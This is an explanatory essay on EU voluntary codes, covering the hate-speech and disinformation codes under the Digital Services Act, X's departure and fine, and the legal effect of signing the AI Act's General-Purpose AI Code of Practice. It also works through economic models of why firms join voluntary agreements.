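For hate speech, the Commission kept a voluntary code and gave it legal backing only after almost nine years. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to it on 31 May 2016, promising to review most valid notifications of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content where necessary.

Civil-society organisations tested the companies by reporting posts and recording what happened. This gave the Commission figures that did not come from the companies themselves, which it largely lacked for terrorist content. In the results it published on 1 June 2017, the companies had removed 59% of the reported content, up from 28% six months earlier. They had reviewed 51% of the notifications within 24 hours, up from 40%, but Facebook was the only company to meet the target of reviewing most of them in that time. By early 2018 the removal rate had reached 70%,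 which the Commission praised in its impact assessment.

The aim was never a removal rate of 100%, because not all reported posts are illegal. The Commission warned that companies could easily mistake lawful speech for illegal hate speech. Review time is a fairer measure, because a company can review a notification promptly whether or not it removes the post.

The improvement on that measure did not last. Companies reviewed about 90% of notifications within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64% in 2022. The removal rate fell from 71% to about 64% over the same two years. The organisations reported different posts each year, so small changes mean little, but a drop of 26 percentage points in prompt reviews is hard to explain that way. The decline happened while the EU was negotiating and adopting the Digital Services Act, which suggests that the prospect of a law was not enough to keep companies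 at their best.

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the national regulators brought a revised version of the code under the Act. The signatories promised to use their best efforts to review at least two thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The original code had promised review of a majority, but the companies had reviewed far more than two thirds in 2020 and close to two thirds in 2022. X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several smaller services signed.

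### What the Digital Services Act adds to a code

The Act has special rules for very large platforms and search engines, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population use every month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission supervises these services itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide yearly turnover. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or public health. They must also undergo independent audits, publish a database of the advertisements they carry, and give researchers access to data. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, so OpenAI now has duties under this Act as well.

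Signing a code is still voluntary under the Act. But once the Commission and the national regulators have accepted a code as part of the Act, the yearly audits must cover the commitments a large platform has made, and taking part can count as one way of reducing a systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to take part when deciding whether a platform has broken the law, but signing a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

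A promise under a code tied to law is riskier to break than one made to the EU Internet Forum in 2016, because an auditor will check whether the company kept it and the Commission will read the findings. This makes the code more useful to a regulator but gives a company a reason to promise less.

### Twitter leaves, and others promise less

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first signatories of the disinformation code in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Much disinformation is legal, so the Commission could not simply order platforms to remove it, as it wanted to do with terrorist propaganda. The code instead covered matters such as advertising revenue, fake accounts, labels for political advertisements, and support for researchers and fact-checkers.

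The stronger version of June 2022 had 34 signatories. It contained 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures, and each signatory chose those relevant to its services, so a company could join without accepting the whole code.

Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. When the signatories published their first reports under the new code in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's for lacking data and giving no information on its commitments to fact-checkers. In May 2023 the company left the code. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced the departure on Twitter on 26 May and warned the company, "You can run but you can't hide." He added that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation under the Digital Services Act from 25 August.

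Leaving initially had little effect on Twitter. The code had no penalty for withdrawal, and the company had already reported poorly as a member. It no longer had to publish reports that compared badly with its competitors'. Its duties under the Act were unaffected, as Breton pointed out, but these were general duties to assess and reduce risks, and they did not require Twitter to do everything it had promised under the code.

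Other platforms stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, or use them to rank or remove content. It said it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the Act, arguing that such fact-checking was not appropriate or effective for its services. Other large signatories also signed up to fewer measures than in 2022, particularly on fact-checking and political advertising.

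On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators accepted the code under the Act, with effect from 1 July. The dates suggest that companies were removing commitments before auditors could hold them to account. Google's letter supports this reading because it linked the company's withdrawal to the code's change of status. There were other influences at the time. American politicians were attacking European rules on online speech, and Meta had announced in early January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

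Google's promises changed more than its behaviour, since it had not been using fact-checks in this way before. To that extent, the narrower text was more accurate. Under the looser code, a company could keep a commitment on paper and do little about it, and outsiders might not notice for years. An audit makes that harder. Some of the commitments the code lost in early 2025 had probably never been carried out.

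X did not object to every voluntary commitment. It signed the hate-speech code a few weeks before the disinformation code came under the Act. The hate speech covered by that code is already illegal, and the Act already requires platforms to review notices of illegal content. The disinformation code committed signatories to addressing lawful speech, which Musk opposed and the Act requires less clearly. His AI company, xAI, was similarly selective when it later signed only one chapter of the GPAI Code.

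### What happened to X

The Commission's first formal proceedings under the Act were against X. It opened them on 18 December 2023, seven months after the company, then called Twitter, left the code. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act.

The Commission fined X for three breaches. X sold its blue check mark to anyone who paid, without properly checking who they were, although users had learned to read the mark as a sign of a verified identity. Its database of advertisements lacked important information and was difficult to search. X also put up unjustified barriers to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and information manipulation when it announced the fine.

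Leaving the code was not one of the three breaches. Two of them concerned advertising transparency and researcher access, which the code also covers, but the Commission could punish X for these only because the Act imposes duties on both. It had no comparable way to enforce the code's provisions on fact-checking. A company that leaves a code must still meet its legal duties, but any promises that went beyond them lapse.

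The Commission also investigated companies that belonged to the disinformation code. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta two months later, and both were signatories. The departure may have drawn the Commission's attention, but these investigations are a reason to doubt that the case was a punishment for leaving.

Cooperation during an investigation made a clearer difference, because the Act allows a platform to offer binding commitments, and the Commission can close that part of the case without a fine if it accepts them. TikTok offered commitments on its own database of advertisements, and the Commission accepted them on the day it fined X. Meta later did the same for its systems for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under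 the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. These commitments are enforceable, unlike promises under a code, and breaking one can itself lead to a fine.

The fine came more than two and a half years after Twitter left the code and almost two years after the Commission opened the case. A company that expects such a delay may reasonably decide that leaving a code carries no immediate risk, even if the law allows large fines. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on how the Act was working, and its evaluation will include the Act's codes of conduct, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

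## The AI Act of 2024: what signing a code of practice gives a company in law

The AI Act introduced duties for general-purpose AI models and codes of practice in the same law, whereas the Digital Services Act gave legal weight to codes that platforms had first signed years earlier. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained neither duties nor codes for these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding the models to untested rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament and the Council eventually agreed on both binding duties and codes.

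### The clauses on codes

Article 53(4) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance" with its duties under Article 53 until a harmonised standard is published. Only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither the code nor the standard must show that it complies by other adequate means.

Article 55(2) repeats this rule for the extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. Under *Article 55*, they must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

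Article 56 of the EU AI Act is mostly addressed to the authorities. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the writing of codes and may invite every provider to take part, but the article does not oblige any provider to sign. The Office should aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, set clear objectives and contain specific commitments. It should also aim to have participants report regularly on what they have done, with allowances for smaller companies.

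Recital 117, in the Act's preamble, explains the purpose of these clauses and describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance (*Recital 117*, copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

The words "until a harmonised standard is published" make the code temporary. When the GPAI Code came out in July 2025, no such standard existed for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one. The Act does not specify what would happen to signatories if a standard were published. Article 56 only requires the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes as standards emerge.

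### Does the code give a presumption of conformity?

A presumption of compliance differs from a means of demonstrating compliance mainly in who has to prove what. Under a presumption, the Commission has to show that the provider is in breach. Adherence to a code is only evidence in the provider's favour, which the Commission weighs with everything else it knows.

Before the drafters had finished the GPAI Code, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* and LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) both claimed that codes give a presumption.

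Their reading has some support. Article 53(4) requires "alternative" adequate means only from providers outside a code, which implies that following the code is itself adequate. The Commission has also published a finding that the GPAI Code covers the legal duties. It would then find it awkward to fine a company that had followed the code fully, and a court might well be reluctant to uphold the fine.

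The wording of the Act counts against treating codes of practice as having the same legal effect as harmonised standards. Article 53(4) grants the presumption of conformity for complying with harmonised standards in the sentence immediately after the one on codes, and recital 117 makes the same distinction. If the legislators had wanted codes and standards to have the same effect, they could have covered both in one sentence.

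Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that, under the GPAI Code, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This wording does less than it may seem to distinguish adherence from a presumption of conformity, which is not conclusive either, since the authorities can rebut it.

The preamble to the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is much clearer. It rules out a presumption and describes codes as having "limited legal effect". This agrees with the text of the original Act, but it is not direct evidence of what the legislators behind that Act meant, because their successors wrote it two years later, after a European election.

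Specialists still disagree about much of Chapter V. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge and a research institute launched a scholarly commentary on the chapter, which includes Article 56. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary therefore sets out the best arguments for each interpretation instead of arguing throughout for one. The amendment that followed three months later leaves little room for a second interpretation of the presumption.

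Adherence to the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, but for now this puts signatories at little disadvantage. No harmonised standard exists yet, so no provider can obtain that presumption for a general-purpose AI model, and adherence to the code is the most widely accepted evidence of compliance a company can offer.

### What the adequacy assessment does

Article 53(4) of the EU AI Act refers to an "approved" code, and at first it was unclear what counted as approval. The original version of Article 56 contained two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the legal duties and publish the result. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act and give it general validity.

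The word "approve" appeared only in the second procedure. On a strict reading, the GPAI Code would have had no legal effect in August 2025, because the Commission had published an assessment but adopted no implementing act. The Commission's questions and answers on the code took a more practical view, that providers could rely on the code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate (European Commission, 2025), and the 2026 amendment confirmed this.

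The amendment also changed who makes the assessment. In 2025 the AI Office and the Board were both responsible for it. When the Commission published its positive finding on 1 August, it noted that the Board would issue a separate one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission now decides alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states therefore have somewhat less formal influence over future codes.

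An adequacy assessment covers only the text of a code, so a company that signs an adequate code and then ignores it has not shown compliance. The assessment is also not final, because the Commission and the Board must regularly check whether the code is achieving its objectives.

### Signing only part of the code

Each chapter of the GPAI Code corresponds to particular duties in the Act.

| Duty | Who has it | Chapter of the GPAI Code |
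|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for businesses that build on the model | All providers, with an exemption for open models that carry no systemic risk | Transparency |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers | Copyright |
| A public summary of the content used for training | All providers | None |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |

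The code does not cover the training summary because the Commission wrote a separate template for it, which it published in final form on 24 July 2025, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies must use the template whether or not they sign the code.

Article 56 expressly allows one kind of partial signature, by providers without a systemic-risk model. They may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means the first two chapters. They may also sign the safety chapter, and the Commission then expects them to name the models they will apply it to.

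The Act does not address the opposite case, in which a provider of a systemic-risk model signs the safety chapter and leaves out the others, as xAI did. The Commission has accepted partial signatures, although one could argue that a company either adheres to a code or does not. Under the Commission's rule, a provider loses the benefits of signing only for the chapters it leaves out. A company that declines the copyright chapter must therefore find another way to prove that it has an adequate copyright policy. Signing would have committed it to specific measures such as a contact point for complaints, which the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists among the chapter's contents.

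This arrangement makes it easier for a reluctant company to sign at least part of the code. It also lets companies avoid the commitments they find most expensive or objectionable, as platforms did under the disinformation code. However, the legal duty behind each chapter of the GPAI Code applies whether or not a company signs it. When Google withdrew from the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments, no equally specific duty took their place.

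### What the Commission promises signatories

Most of the practical advantages of signing come from the European Commission's questions and answers rather than from the Act. The Commission says that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. It also says that signatories will benefit from increased trust because they are open about the measures they take.

A signatory knows in advance what the Commission will look for. This is probably more useful than the promise of trust, which is hard to measure and could be withdrawn by the Commission. The duties in Article 55 are broad, and a company that had to work out what "state of the art" testing means might spend a lot of money on the wrong tests.

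Because the code came out only weeks before the duties applied, the Commission also said that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not carry out all of them immediately. It would assume good faith and help them comply.

There is also no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and if the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. A company that dislikes the changes can presumably decline and prove its compliance by other means.

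### What it asks of everyone else

Providers that do not sign must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the code. The Commission may also send them more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation. These requests can come at any point in a model's life and can concern later modifications as well as the original release.

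The Commission says it will need more detail from companies that do not sign because it will know less about how they comply. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A signatory has already described its methods in a familiar format, but asking others for more detail also makes refusing to sign more burdensome, and the Commission wanted companies to sign.

The gap analysis gives the code some influence over companies that have rejected it. These companies can manage their risks differently, but if they follow the Commission's suggestion, they have to explain each difference from the code. The code then becomes the standard of comparison for the whole industry. However, the Commission presents the gap analysis only as an example, and a company that rejected the code could try to prove its compliance in some other way.

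Requests for access may be the heavier burden. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission demand access to a model's source code and weights, the internal parameters that determine how it behaves. The Commission can ask for every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. The Commission may use outside experts for this work, but it must first check their independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

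The Commission can make the same demands of signatories as of other companies, and has said only that it may make them more often of the others. A few months earlier, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had raised the opposite possibility, that some companies might refuse to sign because they expected the Commission to act first against signatories that failed to comply. The Commission's answers seem designed to discourage that reasoning, but they only state its enforcement policy, which it can change without amending the law.

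### How a signature counts when the Commission sets a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks up to €15 million, three quarters of its turnover.

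The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and there are four grounds for a fine:

- It broke the relevant rules of the Act.
- It failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested.
- It refused access to a model for an evaluation.

The Act does not list breaking a commitment in a code as a ground for a fine. Likewise, when the Commission fined X, leaving a code was not one of the breaches. The Commission has no ground to fine a signatory that drops a promised measure but meets the legal duty in another way. In practice, the broken promise would be a good reason to investigate, and the company would have to explain what it did instead.

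When the Commission sets a fine for an infringement, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor, which is the natural reading if the rule is meant to encourage companies to sign.

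It is harder to predict what would happen to a signatory that promised a safeguard and never introduced it. The Commission might treat the promise as evidence that the company knew what it should have done. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned that signatories could face additional penalties if they broke their commitments. Article 101 does not rule out such penalties within the overall limit on fines, but signing the code cannot raise that limit.

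The procedure gives companies some protection. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures on the basis of an apparent infringement without waiting for the full procedure. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

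### Common rules and general validity

The Act originally gave the Commission two further powers in case voluntary codes proved insufficient: common rules and general validity.

The Commission could adopt common rules by implementing act if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. These rules would apply to every provider and specify how to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The GPAI Code was finished more than two months after its 2 May deadline, but the Commission found it adequate on 1 August, one day before the power would have become available. The Commission has therefore not written common rules for general-purpose AI models.

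The Commission may still be able to impose common rules under Article 56. The date in that article seems to apply only to the first condition, that no code has been finished. If the Commission later found the GPAI Code inadequate, for instance because models had developed risks that the drafters had not foreseen, it could argue that the second condition was met. This gives signatories a reason to accept updates to the code, because the alternative might be rules they have less influence over. The 2026 amendment provides for a similar fallback on the labelling of AI-generated content.

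The meaning of general validity was much less clear, because the Act never defined it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued that general validity could make a code binding on companies that had not signed it. The paper compared this to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to all employers in a sector so that signatories are not at a disadvantage. Recital 117 gives this argument some support, because it presents general validity and common rules as alternatives, and common rules clearly apply to everyone.

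The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also uses the term "general validity", and its usage suggests a narrower interpretation. Under the GDPR, general validity mainly extends a code's recognition from one country to the whole EU. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* considered this reading possible but not very logical for AI models, because the Commission alone supervises their providers and there are no national decisions to extend.

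An intermediate reading was that a generally valid code would not bind anyone directly but would become the only accepted way to prove compliance. Article 53(4) counts against both this reading and the German comparison, because it lets any provider use adequate alternatives and makes no exception for generally valid codes. If the legislators had meant to remove that right, they would probably have said so.

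The uncertainty misled some advisers. Latham & Watkins told clients in *EU AI Act* that the August 2025 endorsement had given the GPAI Code general validity, and in the same sentence described the code as one option for showing compliance. The endorsement was only an adequacy assessment. General validity required an implementing act, which the Commission seems never to have adopted for the code.

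The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act. The amendment that removed this power took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The legislators reasoned that codes had too little legal effect to need such approval. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the theory that approval could have made a code legally binding, though the legislators did not discuss that theory directly. Companies that did not sign the existing code no longer have to worry that the Commission will impose it on them this way.

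### The timetable

The duties applied a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | The detailed rules on evaluations and fines enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

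These dates come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) and, for the detailed rules, from the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The extra time depends on when the model was released, not on whether the company signed the code. A provider that released one model in May 2025 and another in September 2026 has until August 2027 to comply for the first but must comply immediately for the second. The leading developers replace their models so often that the later date probably matters little for their newest products. It matters more for companies whose customers have built software on an older model and do not want to switch.

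During the first year, the AI Office mostly helped providers comply, collected information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office still prefers to start with these dialogues and will use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns. Other EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Board and the fundamental rights agency, have called for strong enforcement.

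A company that did not sign therefore had a year in which it could not be fined. A platform that stayed out of the EU Internet Forum was in a similar position, except that the AI company knew the exact date from which it could first be fined.

### One duty, two routes

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion releases a systemic-risk model in the EU in October 2026. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. One risk is that criminals could use the model to attack computer networks, so the company tests how well the model can do this and adds safeguards.

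A company that has signed the safety chapter sends the AI Office two documents, which the European Commission lists in its instructions to providers. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risks in general, and the Model Report covers an individual model. Officials can compare both with the measures in the code and, if a test is missing, ask why the company did not do what it had promised.

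A company that has not signed sends a report on how it intends to comply with the Act. It may have run the same tests as a signatory, but it must also show that they were the right ones. The code generally asks for testing by independent outside evaluators. If the company used a separate team of its own employees instead, its gap analysis would have to explain why their work was just as reliable. The Commission might accept the explanation, ask for the raw results, or demand access to the model and repeat the tests.

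A company's compliance with Article 55 depends on the quality of its risk assessment, whether or not it signed the code. If its tests were careless and the model turns out to be far more dangerous than the company reported, the maximum fine is €60 million either way. A signatory can ask the Commission to reduce the fine because of the commitments it carried out.

A company that did not sign the code can still get some of the same credit. During an investigation, it can offer to take specific measures against the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding under Article 93. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take these commitments into account when it sets a fine. Unlike a signatory, which can leave the code at any time, the company cannot simply withdraw from a binding commitment, and the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks it.

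## Averting a law and complying with one: how the incentives differ

The platforms in the EU Internet Forum could hope to avert a law, whereas AI providers were already subject to one. Economists have studied the platforms' position since the 1990s, mostly for pollution, because governments often asked an industry to cut its emissions and threatened to legislate if it did not. Research on how inspectors treat companies that take voluntary measures fits the AI providers' position better.

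### What it is worth to avert a law

A common starting point is Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In their model, as Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, a regulator negotiates with one firm, or with a representative of its industry, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write out the condition under which a firm accepts. For a firm that has done nothing beforehand, it comes down to this:

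cost of the commitment ≤ probability of the law × cost of the law

If a law would cost the firm 100 and has a probability of 0.4, the firm will accept commitments costing up to 40. Above that, it would rather risk the law. The limit rises to 70 if the probability is 0.7 and falls to 10 if it is 0.1. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, likewise found that a more probable law generally leads to a more demanding agreement.

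These costs cover only measures the firm would not have taken anyway, because Fleckinger and Glachant count from the point where the firm has already taken every measure that pays for itself. If YouTube needed detection software to keep its advertisers, promising to keep using it added nothing to these costs.

The regulator may also prefer a deal. Suppose cutting pollution by q units costs a firm q², so each further unit costs more than the last. A law requiring a cut of 10 units would then cost the firm 100. If the firm is willing to pay 40, it can cut about 6.3 units. Without a deal, the regulator has a 0.4 chance of getting 10 units, or 4 on average. Both sides therefore gain from any agreement between 4 and 6.3 units, and the regulator also saves the effort of getting a law passed.

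The formula assumes that an agreement ends the threat of a law, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, where the regulator promises not to legislate if the firm agrees. The Commission made no such promise to the platforms. Cooperation that only lowers the probability of a law from 0.4 to 0.3 is worth 10 to the firm, whereas removing the threat entirely would be worth 40.

A firm can also act before anyone asks. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and it pushes less if the firm has already made some improvement, because there is less left to gain. Suppose the firm spends 5 early and this lowers the probability of a law from 0.4 to 0.3. If the talks then fail, the firm expects to pay 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5, or 33.5. The most it will accept in an agreement therefore falls from 40 to 33.5, including the 5 already spent, though an outsider who saw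 only the early effort might take it for goodwill.

### Free riding

Averting a law benefits every firm it would have covered, including those that did nothing to avert it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show the problem with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator will tax emissions unless the factories voluntarily cut their total from 20 units to 16. If only one factory takes part, it has to make the whole cut. The table gives the first factory's profit, then the second's.

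| | Second factory takes part | Second factory does not |
|---|---|---|
| First factory takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| First factory does not | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If the second factory takes part, the first earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so it stays out. If the second stays out, the first earns 84 by joining and only 64 under the tax, so it joins. One factory therefore joins and does all the work, while the other stays out and earns more. The model cannot predict which factory will join.

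With more firms, Dawson and Segerson find that the target can still be met, but only by the smallest group for which taking part is worthwhile. Suppose a law would cost each of ten firms 100, and they can avert it with measures costing 300 in total. If the law is otherwise certain, three firms will pay 100 each. A fourth would drop out, because the other three would still avert the law without it. If the probability of the law is 0.4, no firm will pay more than 40, so it takes eight firms to share the cost. Below 0.3, the measures would not be worthwhile even if all ten firms shared the cost. A weaker threat therefore requires more firms to take part while giving each one less reason to do so. The group may also never form, since no firm would pay the 300 alone.

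This model fits the platform episode only in part. One factory can cut emissions on another's behalf, but Facebook could not delete a file from another company's file-sharing site. Similarly, one AI developer cannot test or secure another's model. Terrorist material also moved to the services of companies that stayed out of the Forum, which made a law more likely. Any of those companies that had not heard of the threat of legislation were not free riding.

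### Signing when the law already applies

Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that if a regulator legislated first and negotiated afterwards, this "would remove the firm's incentive" to make an agreement. That is right when the only reward for an agreement is the absence of a law. The AI Act came before the GPAI Code, but providers still have a reason to sign because the Code offers them an easier way to show compliance.

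A provider that stays on the EU market therefore signs the code if it expects signing to be less burdensome than refusing. Signing means implementing the code's measures, while refusing means finding another way to comply with the law. The provider also weighs how much scrutiny it expects in each case.

Some burdens are the same whether or not a provider signs the code, so they do not affect the choice. In its July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission said it expected all providers of systemic-risk models to report to it proactively. But providers that don't sign can expect to have to explain more and answer more requests for information. The Commission also says that the AI Office will support providers in complying, "especially" signatories. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.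 The think tank interface concludes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the prospect of greater scrutiny will probably make the code the practical route for most providers.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the code's measures cost a provider 50 and its own preferred measures would cost 35. If the provider signed the code, it would spend 5 on answering officials and have a 5% chance of a fine of 100, so its expected cost from scrutiny would be 10. If it did not sign, it would spend 20 on answering officials and have a 20% chance of the same fine, so its expected cost from scrutiny would be 40.

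| Situation | Total if it signs | Total if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 75 | Sign |
| The Act's duties cost 30 more on either route | 90 | 105 | Sign |
| The code's measures alone cost 20 more | 80 | 75 | Refuse |
| The Commission treats holdouts no more strictly than signatories | 60 | 45 | Refuse |
| All scrutiny falls to a quarter | 52.5 | 45 | Refuse |

A firm is more willing to pay to avert a law the more that law would cost it. A provider deciding whether to sign the code compares the costs of two ways to comply, so a more expensive law doesn't affect its choice if it raises both costs equally. In the starting case, the provider refuses to sign if the cost of the code rises by more than 15, or if the expected cost of scrutiny for providers that don't sign falls below 25.

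The result also depends on the provider. A company with few lawyers and no testing methods of its own might have to spend 60 to design and defend its own way of complying. It would sign the code even if the Commission treated signatories and non-signatories alike.

Fines account for much of the difference. Without them, as in the first year of the rules, the two routes tie at 55 in the starting case. A provider that looked only at that year would have had little reason to hurry. The European Commission nevertheless asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, according to its *General FAQ* (2025). A provider that planned further ahead would also have counted the later fines.

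A provider can also make this calculation chapter by chapter. Suppose that in the starting case, with scrutiny included, the safety chapter would cost 35 if the provider signed it and 53 if it complied by its own route, while the copyright chapter would cost 25 and 22 respectively. Signing only the safety chapter would then cost 57 in total, less than signing everything (60) or nothing (75).

### Do regulators go easier on companies that join?

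A provider's incentive to sign depends on whether the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories differently in practice. The best comparable evidence comes from the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The targets went beyond what the law required, and nobody could enforce them. The EPA invited 10,167 companies over the life of the programme, and 1,294 joined.

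Although joining the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program officially made no difference to inspections, Innes and Sam (2008) estimated in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that by 1995 it had reduced inspections at a company's plants by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical method, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. Their sample covered about 320 manufacturers. Companies seem to have expected this benefit, since those that had faced enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

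In Maxwell and Decker's theory (*Voluntary Environmental Investment and Responsive Regulation*, 2006), which fits these results, a company invests voluntarily to make an existing law cheaper to comply with, and the regulator responds to the investment. But Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts*, found that state regulators made fewer inspections at plants with lower toxic releases relative to their output in only two of the four manufacturing industries studied.

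The American programme differs from the GPAI Code in two ways that could matter. The EPA denied giving any reward, while the Commission advertises one. American inspectors already visited these factories regularly, so companies knew what they stood to gain, whereas AI providers had to decide before the Commission had enforced the rules against anybody. The reduction in inspections appeared only in the programme's second year, which suggests that a difference between signatories and holdouts would not appear immediately.

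Innes and Sam also found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They take this as a sign that companies hoped to head off stricter rules. A company can therefore join a single programme to seek both easier treatment under the present law and a milder law in future.

### Six predictions about AI developers

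The averted-law model describes how a firm decides what to do when a law is possible, and the compliance model describes how a provider decides when a law already applies to it. The two models lead to the same predictions about AI developers in some cases and different ones in others. Predicting developers' later conduct is a harder test of either model than explaining the Code's signatories, who have been publicly known since 2025, because it is easy to make a model fit a known result.

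1. *Who joins.* The models disagree. If developers behave like firms averting a law, some will stay out because others have already done enough, and each new signature gives the rest less reason to sign. In the compliance model, a holdout gains nothing from other companies' signatures, and may attract more attention as holdouts become rarer. Most providers should then sign, and those that refuse should object to particular measures or be confident in their own methods.

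2. *Whether commitments exceed existing practice.* Both models predict that companies will prefer to promise what they already do. They differ on how much more a company will accept. Under a threat, the limit depends on how likely the law is. Under an existing law, a provider should accept new work that the law would require of it anyway and resist anything further. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that companies lose their reason to exceed the minimum if regulators enforce voluntary extras like legal duties.

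3. *Partial signing.* The compliance model predicts it wherever a company finds one chapter much more expensive than its own alternative. The averted-law model gives a less definite answer. A partial promise is useful only if it makes a law less likely, and the legislature might pass the law because of the part that is missing.

4. *Conduct where nobody measures.* Both models predict that companies will put less effort into promises that nobody checks. Xepapadeas and Passa (2004), in *Participation in and Compliance with Public Voluntary Environmental Programs*, treat joining and complying as separate decisions, and a company can free ride by signing and then doing little. The models differ on whose checks matter. A company averting a law needs to impress politicians and the press, so its visible measures should improve most. A provider should care more about what the AI Office can demand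 to see, and its unpublished work should improve once fines become possible.

5. *The effect of weaker enforcement.* Both models predict less effort, for different reasons. A less likely law supports smaller commitments. Under an existing law, weaker enforcement narrows the gap between signatories and holdouts, so fewer companies should sign. Those that have signed may not leave, because leaving attracts attention. They may simply do less, which outsiders would find harder to notice.

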